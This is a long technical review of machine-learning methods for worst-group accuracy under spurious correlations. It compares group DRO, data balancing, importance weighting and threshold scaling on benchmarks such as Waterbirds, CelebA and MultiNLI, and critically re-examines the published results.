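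The bias nearly vanishes when one group is clearly worse than the rest. The invented Waterbirds classifier gets 60% in its worst group and 80% in the next, and with hundreds of images in each, chance will almost never reverse their order. The bias mostly affects classifiers with similar accuracy across groups, which robust training aims to produce. The measured gain of such training over ordinary training will therefore be slightly too small, at least on small test sets.

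Repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't remove the bias if the test images stay the same. The result also depends on whether runs are averaged before or after taking the minimum across groups. If one run scores 80% and 90% on two groups and another scores 90% and 80%, the mean of the two WGA figures is 80%, while the minimum of the mean group accuracies is 85%. The first figure describes a typical single network, and the second describes the method's average behaviour in each group.

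### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Even an exact WGA figure might be of little help in choosing a method for other data. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the scores that Yang and colleagues had published for about twenty methods and found that the benchmarks often disagreed. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. NICO++ is a set of photographs of common objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, water or dim light. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on groups of equal size, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

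A ceiling on the scores doesn't explain the disagreement. Mean WGA was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the methods' scores varied about equally on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. The team found similar disagreement in the published WILDS results.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
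- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of WGA across methods.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one network normally and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, then compare the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

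$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group}\mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group}\mid \text{ordinary network})}$$

A large $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot, while a $K$ near zero means the shortcut isn't the main difficulty. This can't be determined from the association between label and attribute alone. Replacing every Waterbirds background with random noise, for example, would leave the recorded association unchanged, but a network could no longer exploit it.

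They tested $K$ on altered data. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the bird, and fell when they added noise to the background. They also built two new benchmarks as checks. Citybirds replaces the Waterbirds backgrounds with urban and rural scenes, and should behave like the original. The other benchmark involves classifying photographs from Asia and Europe as animals or plants, and the region is so hard to see that it offers no practical shortcut.

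The team then plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. Agreement should fall as the difference grows, and the steepness of that fall is the convergent validity score.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of group accuracies, ordinary training | Spread of WGA across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
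| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals or plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a set of everyday photographs whose backgrounds tend to match their classes, fails all three requirements. The version in the comparison has no background labels, so the groups are the classes, and ordinary training does about equally well on all of them. MultiNLI and the animals-or-plants task meet the first two requirements but fail the third.

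The verdict on ImageNetBG is convincing, but the one on MultiNLI is weaker than it looks. $K$ depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues say that values from BERT, which they use for text, aren't comparable with values from the image network ResNet-50. But MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks in the comparison, so the slope for either must rely on image benchmarks. Bell and colleagues also stress that they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI for a purpose its creators never intended, not the dataset itself.

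MetaShift passes, but perhaps it shouldn't inspire much confidence. Its reported scores, such as 80.00%, 75.90% and 72.31%, are consistent with averages of three training runs on a worst group of 65 images. If the group is that size, a single score near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is more than the whole 2.95-point spread between methods.

Bell and colleagues then ask how a developer should pick a method for new data. Group DRO has the highest average WGA over all benchmarks, but resampling, which draws equally from every group during training, has the highest average over the valid ones. Resampling does better than group DRO on six of nine datasets. They also suggest computing $K$ for the new data and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. This gives the highest WGA on five of eight datasets, counting a tie.

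The margins are often tiny. On CelebA, the closest-benchmark choice scores 87.41% and group DRO 87.22%, a difference of one correct answer in 540 over three runs. On MetaShift, the closest-benchmark choice scores 7.7 points below resampling. Averaged over the eight datasets, it is half a point worse than the choice based on valid benchmarks. The evidence that benchmarks disagree seems much stronger than the evidence for choosing by the closest benchmark.

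Bell and colleagues also argue that researchers shouldn't use CelebA for benchmarking at all, because it ties hair colour to a binary gender that outside annotators assigned.

### Two validation images per group

Developers need group accuracies before the final test, when they choose a method's settings. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the researchers made this step as hard as they expected it to be in medicine. For four of their five image datasets, they used only 800 training and 200 validation images, with the same strong skew in both sets. In the "symmetric" version, two groups each make up 49% of the images and the other two each make up 1%. In the "asymmetric" version, the shares are 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%. In both versions, each 1% group has eight training images and two validation images.

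The test sets are much larger. In three of them, all groups are the same size, between 400 and 4,850 images each depending on the dataset. The fourth, a hair-colour task built from CelebA, remains unbalanced, with 165 images in its smallest group. The fifth dataset, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, was too small to rearrange, so the researchers kept its natural proportions throughout.

The results for ordinary training show how far the verdict of an average depends on the composition:

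| Dataset | Plain accuracy, validation | Plain accuracy, test | Group-balanced accuracy, test | WGA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric (balanced test set) | 97.5% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Tissue images, symmetric (balanced test set) | 99.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Hair colour, asymmetric (skewed test set) | 89.0% | 86.9% | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Follicles (skewed test set) | 89.3% | 84.5% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

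In Squares, an artificial dataset, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Plain test accuracy exposes the shortcut because its test set is balanced. On the hair-colour and follicle tasks, plain accuracy barely changes between validation and test, so a developer who looked only at that number would see little wrong.

Computing group accuracies on the validation set should help, but a group with two examples can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. In the symmetric version, one more correct answer raises group-balanced accuracy by 12.5 points if it is in a minority group and by about 0.26 points if it is in a majority group. For the tissue images in the table, group-balanced accuracy was 75.0% on the validation set, almost 20 points above the test figure.

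Trying many settings makes this worse. A classifier that is right on 40% of a minority group has a 16% chance of getting both validation examples right. With 20 such classifiers whose errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets both right and so looks perfect on the group. Real candidates make similar errors, so the true chance is lower, but picking the best one still biases the validation score upwards. Taking the minimum across groups biases the score downwards, but the two biases won't necessarily cancel.

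The researchers saw the effect repeatedly. One method removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal representation at a layer they had to choose. On the asymmetric hair-colour task, the validation score was highest at layer 1 and the test score at layer 6. For the follicles, the configuration with the best validation score reached a group-balanced accuracy of 76.6% on the test set, while a nearly identical one they didn't choose would have reached 81.1%. On Squares, where two examples represent a group fairly well, the validation and test scores were highest at the same layer.

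On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark as the shortcut, group DRO had a WGA of 4.8% when trained with the true group labels. Its WGA was 40.8% with labels that the researchers inferred by clustering explanations of the network's decisions, even though only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. The worse labels presumably didn't help the training. The researchers attribute such reversals to the two-example validation groups, which make the choice of the final model close to random.

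This limits what the study can show about the methods. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds artificially altered images to the training data, performed best overall. It needs no group labels, and the researchers selected its models by a different score, so part of its lead may come from better model selection rather than better training. It also used information that the other methods lacked, from an unbiased classifier standing in for a human expert.

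### What a balanced validation set gives away

Standard Waterbirds experiments avoid this dependence on chance because the validation set, like the test set, is split evenly between backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues note that a developer would normally set aside a random part of the training data, which would have the same skew. They balanced the validation set so that they could compare training methods under stable settings, and expected tuning on a skewed set to be harder and noisier.

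Balancing the backgrounds in the validation set gives every method information about the target distribution. The balanced set exposes a classifier that relies on the background alone, whereas a random part of the training data would not. The developer can reject such a classifier without group labels because whoever assembled the validation set has already balanced the backgrounds.

The same holds for any adjustable setting, including the number of training passes, the weight penalty or the strength of a prior correction. Tuning the prior correction on balanced data amounts to estimating the target proportions. A method can therefore be classed as needing no group information in training and still depend on a validation set that was built using group information.

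The amount of data matters too. The Waterbirds validation set is a quarter the size of the training set, but half of its waterbirds are on land, so it has well over a hundred images of waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in training. Methods that train on held-out images as well as tuning on them gain most from this. DFR normally uses a held-out balanced set. In the reproducibility study it had to reuse eight training images per group, most of which the network already classified perfectly, and group-balanced accuracy on symmetric Squares rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of separate data probably weakened DFR. A developer with only ten examples of a rare group would also have no separate data to give it.

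## Does balancing the training data maximise worst-group accuracy?

If worst-group accuracy (WGA) were the same as accuracy on a balanced test set, developers could maximise it by balancing the training data. Experiments with balancing methods test whether the two are the same, but imperfectly, because balanced training can miss the highest WGA for either of two reasons. Equal proportions may be the wrong target, or the data may contain too few examples of a rare group to learn from. The usual comparison is group DRO, which trains for the worst group without fixing the proportions in advance.

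### How the methods work

Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies the loss on every example by one over its group's share of the training data. The shares then cancel:

$$\sum_g p_g\cdot\frac{1}{p_g}\,L_g(\theta)=\sum_g L_g(\theta)$$

The result is $m$ times the loss on a uniform mixture of the $m$ groups, so both have the same minimum.

Equal-probability sampling has the same objective on average. It fills each place in a training batch by picking a group at random, then an example from that group. Sagawa and colleagues used this version in their experiments because it had done better than similar methods in an earlier comparison. Subsampling instead deletes examples at random once, before training, until every group is the same size as the smallest.

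Sampling repeats the rare examples many times, and subsampling discards most of the common ones. The table shows the extent of both, with one pass defined as as many draws as there are training examples. CivilComments has four groups here, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the eight identities.

| Task | Appearances per pass of each example in the smallest group | Examples left after subsampling | Share kept |
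|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 21 | 224 | 4.7% |
| CelebA | 29 | 5,548 | 3.4% |
| MultiNLI | 23 | 9,126 | 4.4% |
| CivilComments | 5 | 50,924 | 18.9% |

Group DRO keeps an adjustable weight $q_g$ for each group and alternates between two updates. At each step it draws a group at random and an example from that group. It then raises the group's weight according to the loss $\ell$ on that example and rescales all the weights to add up to 1:

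$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$$

Next it changes the network's parameters to reduce the loss, in a step proportional to the group's new weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the step sizes. If two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta_q=0.01$, then after a hundred updates for each group the harder group has $e\approx 2.7$ times the weight of the other, or 73% of the total. As training reduces the harder group's loss, its weight grows more slowly.

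In the game between nature and the statistician, nature updates $q$ and the statistician updates $\theta$. Group DRO therefore searches for the least favourable mixture and the best model for it at the same time. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. There is no such guarantee for neural networks. An earlier version of the algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, and the team found it unstable in some settings. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

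### Ordinary training, upweighting and group DRO compared

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training, equal-probability sampling (which they call upweighting) and group DRO. They tried the same range of weight penalties for all three and stopped at the pass with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The test results, with standard errors in brackets, are from 2019:

| WGA | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
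|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, upweighting achieves most of the gain. Its 5.6-point deficit on CelebA amounts to ten of 180 photographs, or about 1.5 standard errors assuming the two results are independent. The Waterbirds difference is about two standard errors. Neither difference is strong evidence that equal proportions are the wrong target.

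The comparison also favours group DRO slightly, because the search for its best settings included an extra adjustment. Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss, so the adjusted version adds an allowance to each group's training loss before it looks for the worst:

$$\max_g\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here $\hat L_g$ is the loss on the group's $n_g$ training examples, and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. On Waterbirds, the best value of $C$ was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss on waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss on landbirds on land. With $C=4$ the method overcompensated, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. The adjustment would not change which model minimises a weighted average of the group losses, since it would only add a constant to that average.

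To limit this advantage, the team tried the adjustment with only one strength of weight penalty, but the adjustment may still account for group DRO's lead on Waterbirds. In separate experiments without it, group DRO reached 84.6% with a strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping, both below upweighting's 88.0%. Those experiments covered fewer settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting did no better than ordinary training, and group DRO beat upweighting by 12.9 points, about six standard errors. Sagawa and colleagues note that equal weights don't necessarily produce equal losses, because some groups are easier to fit than others. On MultiNLI, upweighting seems to have emphasised the rarest group too much, to the detriment of the others.

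### Why weights can stop mattering

A large network can fit every training example. If the loss $\ell_i$ on each example is zero, the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$ is zero for any positive weights $w_i$, so the choice of weights doesn't affect which networks minimise it.

In practice, losses get close to zero without reaching it, so the weights could still influence which solution training finds. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, explain why this influence disappears in a simple case. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, ordinary training of a linear classifier with logistic loss converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Only those nearest examples, called support vectors, determine its position. Giving an example twenty times the weight doesn't change where the example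 lies, so the final boundary is the same. Subsampling can remove support vectors, so it can change the boundary even without regularisation.

Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data. A core feature separates the two classes almost perfectly, a spurious feature agrees with the class less reliably but is faster to learn, and 1,200 further features are pure noise. With ordinary training, the classifier used the spurious feature for the majority examples and memorised the minority ones using the noise. With subsampled groups, it relied on the core feature. Sampling the groups with equal probability had the same effect, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

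Regularisation restores the influence of the weights by preventing a perfect fit. A strong penalty on large network weights or a short training run leaves some examples wrong, and the training objective then determines which ones. Sagawa and colleagues show this for group DRO:

| Test WGA | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
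| Default settings, trained to a near-perfect fit | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation raises WGA under group DRO but lowers it under ordinary training, where a model that can't fit all the data fits the rare groups worst. The penalty had to be 10,000 times its usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. A strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where early stopping raised group DRO's WGA from 66.4% to 77.7%. At the default settings, group DRO was already 16.9 points ahead of ordinary training on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

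Measurements by Idrissi and colleagues agree with the linear theory. When they allowed only models with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping, the best WGA, averaged over four datasets, fell by 12.0 points for equal-probability sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling.

### Discarding 97% of the data

Idrissi and colleagues tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran every combination five times. They chose the best combination by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

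| WGA | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal-probability sampling of groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling of groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Subsampling comes within 1.3 points of group DRO on CelebA, even though, as Chatterji and colleagues point out, it discards 97% of the training images. It also trains about seven times faster. Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI, without which subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

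Ordinary training reached a WGA of 63.7% on Waterbirds in 2019 and 85.5% in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. They searched over more settings, including the batch size, and this seems to have produced most of the gain that previously came from balancing. On Waterbirds, equal-probability sampling beat ordinary training by 24.3 points in the older comparison and by 2.1 points in theirs.

This makes the group labels in the validation set very valuable. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead lowered mean WGA by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 15.6 for ordinary training. Each loss was larger than the 7-point difference between ordinary training and group DRO, so the score used to choose among trained models mattered more than the training method.

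MultiNLI is the exception again. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for a shortcut that rarely applies. They count a negation word in 14,671 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 7.1%. A classifier has to learn other features to do well on the remaining 93%, so the shortcut can't dominate. Balancing raises the share of pairs with a negation word to one half. Subsampling does this by cutting the data to 9,126 pairs, and the shortage of examples cancels the gain from removing the weak correlation. Group DRO can adjust how far it shifts the group weights according to the losses.

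However, too little data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because equal-probability sampling drew from the same 206,175 pairs as group DRO and its WGA was still 8.4 points lower. Equal proportions seem to be the wrong target, at least for MultiNLI.

Idrissi and colleagues also argue that sampling with early stopping is close to subsampling, because training ends before the network has seen most of the majority examples. They estimate that their best CelebA model saw only 44% of these examples. But their formula gives 44% for a single pass, if a pass has as many draws as there are images. They list about six passes for that model, enough to see about 97%. The two methods therefore seem less similar than Idrissi and colleagues suggest.

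### A limit set by the smallest group

Chatterji and colleagues set out to explain why discarding so much data does so little harm. For each learning method, they take the data distribution on which its excess error on a uniform mixture of two groups is highest. The lowest value that any method can achieve in this worst case is the minimax excess risk. Under label shift, where the groups are the classes, the full bound is

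$$\text{minimax excess risk}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of training examples from the smaller class. The size of the larger class doesn't appear.

The theorem assumes two classes and a learner that knows the class of each training example. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, although Chatterji and colleagues say the proof extends easily to more dimensions. The density of inputs within each class must be smooth, meaning that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Beyond this smoothness, the learner knows nothing about the data.

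They then show that a simple method matches this rate. It subsamples the larger class, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a number of bins proportional to $n_{\min}^{1/3}$, and predicts the more common label in each bin. Its excess error is at most a constant times $1/n_{\min}^{1/3}$, so in the worst case no method can improve on subsampling by more than a constant factor.

A constant factor can matter a great deal in practice. The theorem determines how fast the error can fall (halving the limit takes eight times as many minority examples), but it provides little information about the level of the error. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the formula gives a limit of 0.015 percentage points, far below any difference that a benchmark could detect.

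The worst case also assumes no knowledge beyond smoothness. A developer who knows that the background is irrelevant, or who starts from a network that already recognises birds, isn't facing the worst distribution in the theorem. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that a method has to exploit some structure in the shift to beat subsampling. Their survey of published results includes a case where other methods did much better. On a version of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with a ten-to-one class imbalance, subsampling reached 53.1% and the best method reached 59.5%.

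For group-covariate shift, where the groups contain different inputs but follow the same labelling rule, the limit also depends on the majority data. If $\tau$ is the overlap between the two groups' inputs, the lower bound is

$$\frac{1}{200\,\bigl(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\mathrm{maj}}\,\tau\bigr)^{1/3}}$$

With no overlap, the bound depends only on $n_{\min}$. Majority data begin to help when the overlap reaches roughly $n_{\min}/n_{\mathrm{maj}}$, which is small when the imbalance is severe. With 56 minority and 3,498 majority examples, an overlap of 10% lowers the bound by 37%. The guarantee for subsampling doesn't improve with overlap, so the proof doesn't rule out that methods using all the data could do better when there is overlap. Chatterji and colleagues consider large overlaps unrealistic, but that is a judgement about real data, not part of the theorem.

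In a small experiment, networks were trained to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, and tested on equal numbers of both. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered it. Adding both, at five cats to one dog, was less than 2 points better than adding the dogs alone. This fits the theory and suggests that a developer with a limited budget should spend it on more examples of the rare class.

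None of this shows that balancing maximises WGA, because the theorem concerns the error on a uniform mixture.

### When class balancing lowers WGA

Developers often lack the group labels needed to balance the groups, but they can balance the classes using the labels they already have. Class balancing can increase the influence of a rare group that belongs to the rarer class. It does not remove a spurious correlation, since 95% of the waterbirds in a class-balanced set would still be on water.

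Idrissi and colleagues found that results depend on how the developer balances the classes. Sampling each class with equal probability gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, 2.7 points better than ordinary training. It also beat Just Train Twice (74.1%), a method that trains one network briefly and then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first misclassified. Subsampling the classes averaged only 69.6%, and the team advised against it.

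*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) complicates this advice. The study fine-tuned pretrained networks, ConvNeXt-V2 for images and BERT for text, until the training loss was very low, with no early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, balancing the classes by equal-probability sampling or by upweighting caused WGA to collapse as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. Subsampling the classes avoided the collapse.

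They think the cause is overfitting to the rare group within the rare class. Non-blond faces outnumber blond ones in CelebA by 5.7 to 1, so class-balanced sampling shows the network each photograph of a blond man 5.7 times as often as each photograph of a non-blond person. After many passes, the network has memorised the 1,387 photographs of blond men. Well-chosen early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which would explain why Idrissi and colleagues got good results from the same technique. But Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose when to stop, and a developer who balances the classes because they lack group labels may be unable to do that.

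Subsampling the classes has a different weakness, which is that it can shrink a group that is already small. On Waterbirds, the larger class also contains a small group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 landbirds on water, and WGA falls. This doesn't happen on CelebA, because its only small group is in the smaller class and keeps all its images. Whether subsampling the classes helps or hurts can therefore depend on which class contains the rare groups.

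LaBonte and colleagues propose combining the two techniques. The developer deletes part of the larger class, for example until it is twice the size of the smaller one, and then samples the two classes equally often from what remains. The network trains on more of the larger class than with full subsampling, and with fewer repeats than with sampling alone. With a two-to-one ratio, the combination reached 81.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for sampling alone. With three to one, it reached 77.6% on CivilComments, the best of the methods they compared. On CelebA, full subsampling was best, at 74.1%.

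The improvement on Waterbirds is small, at 1.2 points averaged over three runs. On all three datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy on the validation set gave the same method or ratio as selecting by WGA. This is perhaps the more useful result in practice, because worst-class accuracy needs no group labels. However, the even backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set would have helped the two metrics agree on that dataset.

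### Larger pretrained models and uneven features

LaBonte and colleagues also varied the size of the pretrained networks, from 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had a higher WGA, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, increasing model size did not clearly improve WGA and sometimes lowered it, most severely on CivilComments. Average training accuracy rose with size in every case, so it could not show when WGA had failed to improve. These models are small by current standards, and the trend may not hold for larger ones.

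Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the evidence to CLIP, a stronger pretrained model. Correcting for a uniform mixture raised its WGA on Waterbirds far above the level of ordinary training. Pretraining evidently doesn't remove the effect of imbalance, and equal proportions are a good target for this task.

Whether equal group proportions are the best target depends partly on how spread out each group is in the network's features. In the example of the two bell curves, the more widely spread class needed a larger share of the data to maximise worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues measured a similar spread in trained networks by computing the variance of each group's features in the direction where it is largest. Within the same class, this variance was almost always larger for the minority group than for the majority group, even after class balancing.

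If the bell-curve result carries over to networks, minority groups may need more than an equal share of the training data. This is a conjecture, because networks have many features and a rare group's examples may be more spread out only because the network has learned them less well. The group with the largest variance also didn't always have the lowest accuracy. The class with the greatest imbalance in variance had the largest accuracy gap in nine of twelve runs, but chance alone would produce about five or six matches.

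### Estimating one target distribution

Equal proportions are only one possible target. Shen and Zhao (2024), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, start from the distribution of the test data and work out which weights make training match it. Importance sampling is a standard way to calculate an average over one distribution using examples from another. If each training example has the weight

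$$g(x,y)=\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

then the weighted average loss over the training distribution equals the plain average loss over the test distribution. The difficulty is that the developer doesn't know $P_{\text{test}}$.

Shen and Zhao claim that a single estimated distribution is enough to find the weights, under five assumptions:

- Any combination of input and label that occurs in the test data can also occur in the training data.
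- Inputs with a given label and attribute have the same distribution in both.
- In the test data, all attribute values are equally common within each class.
- The class frequencies are the same in both.
- The training data consist of a part that resembles the test data and a part in which the attribute always matches the label.

The only remaining unknown is the probability that an example's attribute matches its label, given the input and the label. When the attribute is obvious from the input, as with most Waterbirds backgrounds, this probability is 0 or 1 and the weights become simple. If $\pi$ is the share of the training data that resembles the test data, and the attribute has $L$ possible values, then

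$$g=\frac{1}{\pi+L(1-\pi)}\ \text{for a match},\qquad g=\frac{1}{\pi}\ \text{for a mismatch}$$

In Waterbirds, $L$ is 2 and 95% of the birds match their background, which implies that $\pi$ is 0.1. The weights are about 0.53 for birds on their usual background and 10 for the others, a ratio of 19 to 1. This ratio cancels the correlation exactly. (When the attribute is uncertain, the general formula is more complicated, and the version printed in the theorem drops a factor of $1-\pi$ that is present in the preceding line of the proof.)

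In the resulting target, landbirds remain more than three times as common as waterbirds, and each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, unlike in the uniform mixture, where all four groups are equally common. This almost exactly matches the composition of the Waterbirds test set, so the weights suit pooled accuracy on that set. Shen and Zhao offer no theoretical result for WGA, but they argue that training on any weighted average can raise it only as a by-product of assuming the wrong test distribution. This claim is too strong, because for convex losses the best worst-group model always minimises the average loss on some mixture of the groups. However, their analysis does show that resampling to equal groups amounts to assuming a group-balanced test set.

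They compared their weights with existing methods using known attributes, and chose all models by average validation accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, WGA | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.3% | 67.8% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| Equal-probability sampling | 93.7% | 80.7% | 84.6% | 62.2% |
| Group DRO | 92.0% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 56.5% |
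| Shen and Zhao's weights | 94.0% | 83.2% | 87.9% | 43.3% |

It isn't clear how much of the Waterbirds result the theory explains. Shen and Zhao report that $\pi=0.85$ worked well across datasets when they did not know the composition. Taken literally, that value weights a mismatched bird only 1.35 times as heavily as a matched one, whereas the training counts imply a ratio of 19 to 1.

On CivilComments, their weights gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest WGA in the table. WGA was 4.8 points lower than with ordinary training, though this could be partly chance, since scores varied by two or three points between runs. Another plausible reason is that the target distribution keeps the class frequencies, so only about 11% of comments are toxic, and a classifier that misses many of them loses little average accuracy. Equal-probability sampling raises the toxic share to one half, which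 doesn't match the test set, but it increased WGA by 14 points.

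## What does a higher worst-group accuracy cost on other measures?

Equal-probability sampling on CivilComments raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 14 points, but average accuracy fell by three points. This trade-off is common, partly because a developer can raise WGA without improving the features that a network has learned, just by changing how readily it predicts a label such as "toxic" or "blond".

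### Moving the decision threshold

A network trained on CelebA gives each photograph a probability of blond hair and labels it "blond" if that probability is above 50%. With ordinary training, many blond men get a probability below 50%. Lowering the threshold to 25% catches more of them, but it also mislabels more dark-haired people as blond. Accuracy on dark-haired people starts out high, so WGA still goes up, but there are far more of them, so average accuracy goes down.

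Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, turn this into a general procedure. Class-specific scaling multiplies the network's score $\hat p_c(x)$ for each class $c$ by a factor $s_c$ and picks the class with the largest product:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c\ s_c\,\hat p_c(x)$$

If the factor is $s$ for "blond" and 1 for the other class, the network predicts "blond" when that class's probability exceeds $1/(1+s)$, so $s=3$ gives the 25% threshold. Seo and Han try 401 factors, from about 1/17,000 to 17,000. Each factor gives one pair of average accuracy and WGA, and the pairs trace a curve. The developer picks the factor with the highest WGA on a validation set with group labels and applies it to new data. The search takes seconds and needs no retraining. The prior correction also rescales scores, but it calculates its factors from the group proportions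 instead of finding them by trial, as class-specific scaling does.

The results below are for CelebA with a ResNet-18, a small image network. The last column is explained further down.

| Training | WGA | Average accuracy | WGA after scaling | Worst-group coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.5% | 95.5% | 82.1% | 83.0 |
| Classes reweighted | 70.6% | 94.2% | 82.7% | 82.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.1% | 89.8% | 82.9% | 77.3 |
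| Groups subsampled | 87.8% | 91.9% | 88.3% | 83.6 |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 87.3 |

Scaling raised the ordinary network's WGA from 34.5% to 82.1%, level with two methods that had looked far better, but lowered its average accuracy from 95.5% to 92.2%. In a test set of 19,962 photographs with 180 blond men, that is about 86 more blond men classified correctly and about 660 more mistakes in total. The starting WGA was low, however. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from ordinary training on CelebA, with a larger network, by choosing its settings for WGA.

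On Waterbirds, the same adjustment raised WGA only from 76.3% to 81.6%, probably because both classes contain a rare group, unlike in CelebA. A factor that favours "waterbird" therefore helps waterbirds on land but hurts landbirds on water.

Seo and Han get around this by letting the factor vary between images. They sort the validation images into 20 clusters by their features, find the best factor for each cluster, and give every test image the factor of its cluster. Ordinary training then reached a WGA of 89.3% on Waterbirds and an average accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 88.0% and 95.8% for group DRO. In another version, the factor depends on a second network's estimate of the attribute. On CelebA, the ordinary network then reached a WGA of 88.4%, the same as group DRO, even when the estimator had attribute labels for only 0.1% of the training images, or about 160 photographs.

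So the ordinary network's features already contained most of what a robust classifier needed. Seo and Han acknowledge that scaling doesn't teach a network better features, and they suspect that many training methods also fail to do so and mainly adjust the predictions. Their results don't support this on every dataset. On satellite images, class-specific scaling added only 1.2 points to the WGA of ordinary training, although group DRO did no better there.

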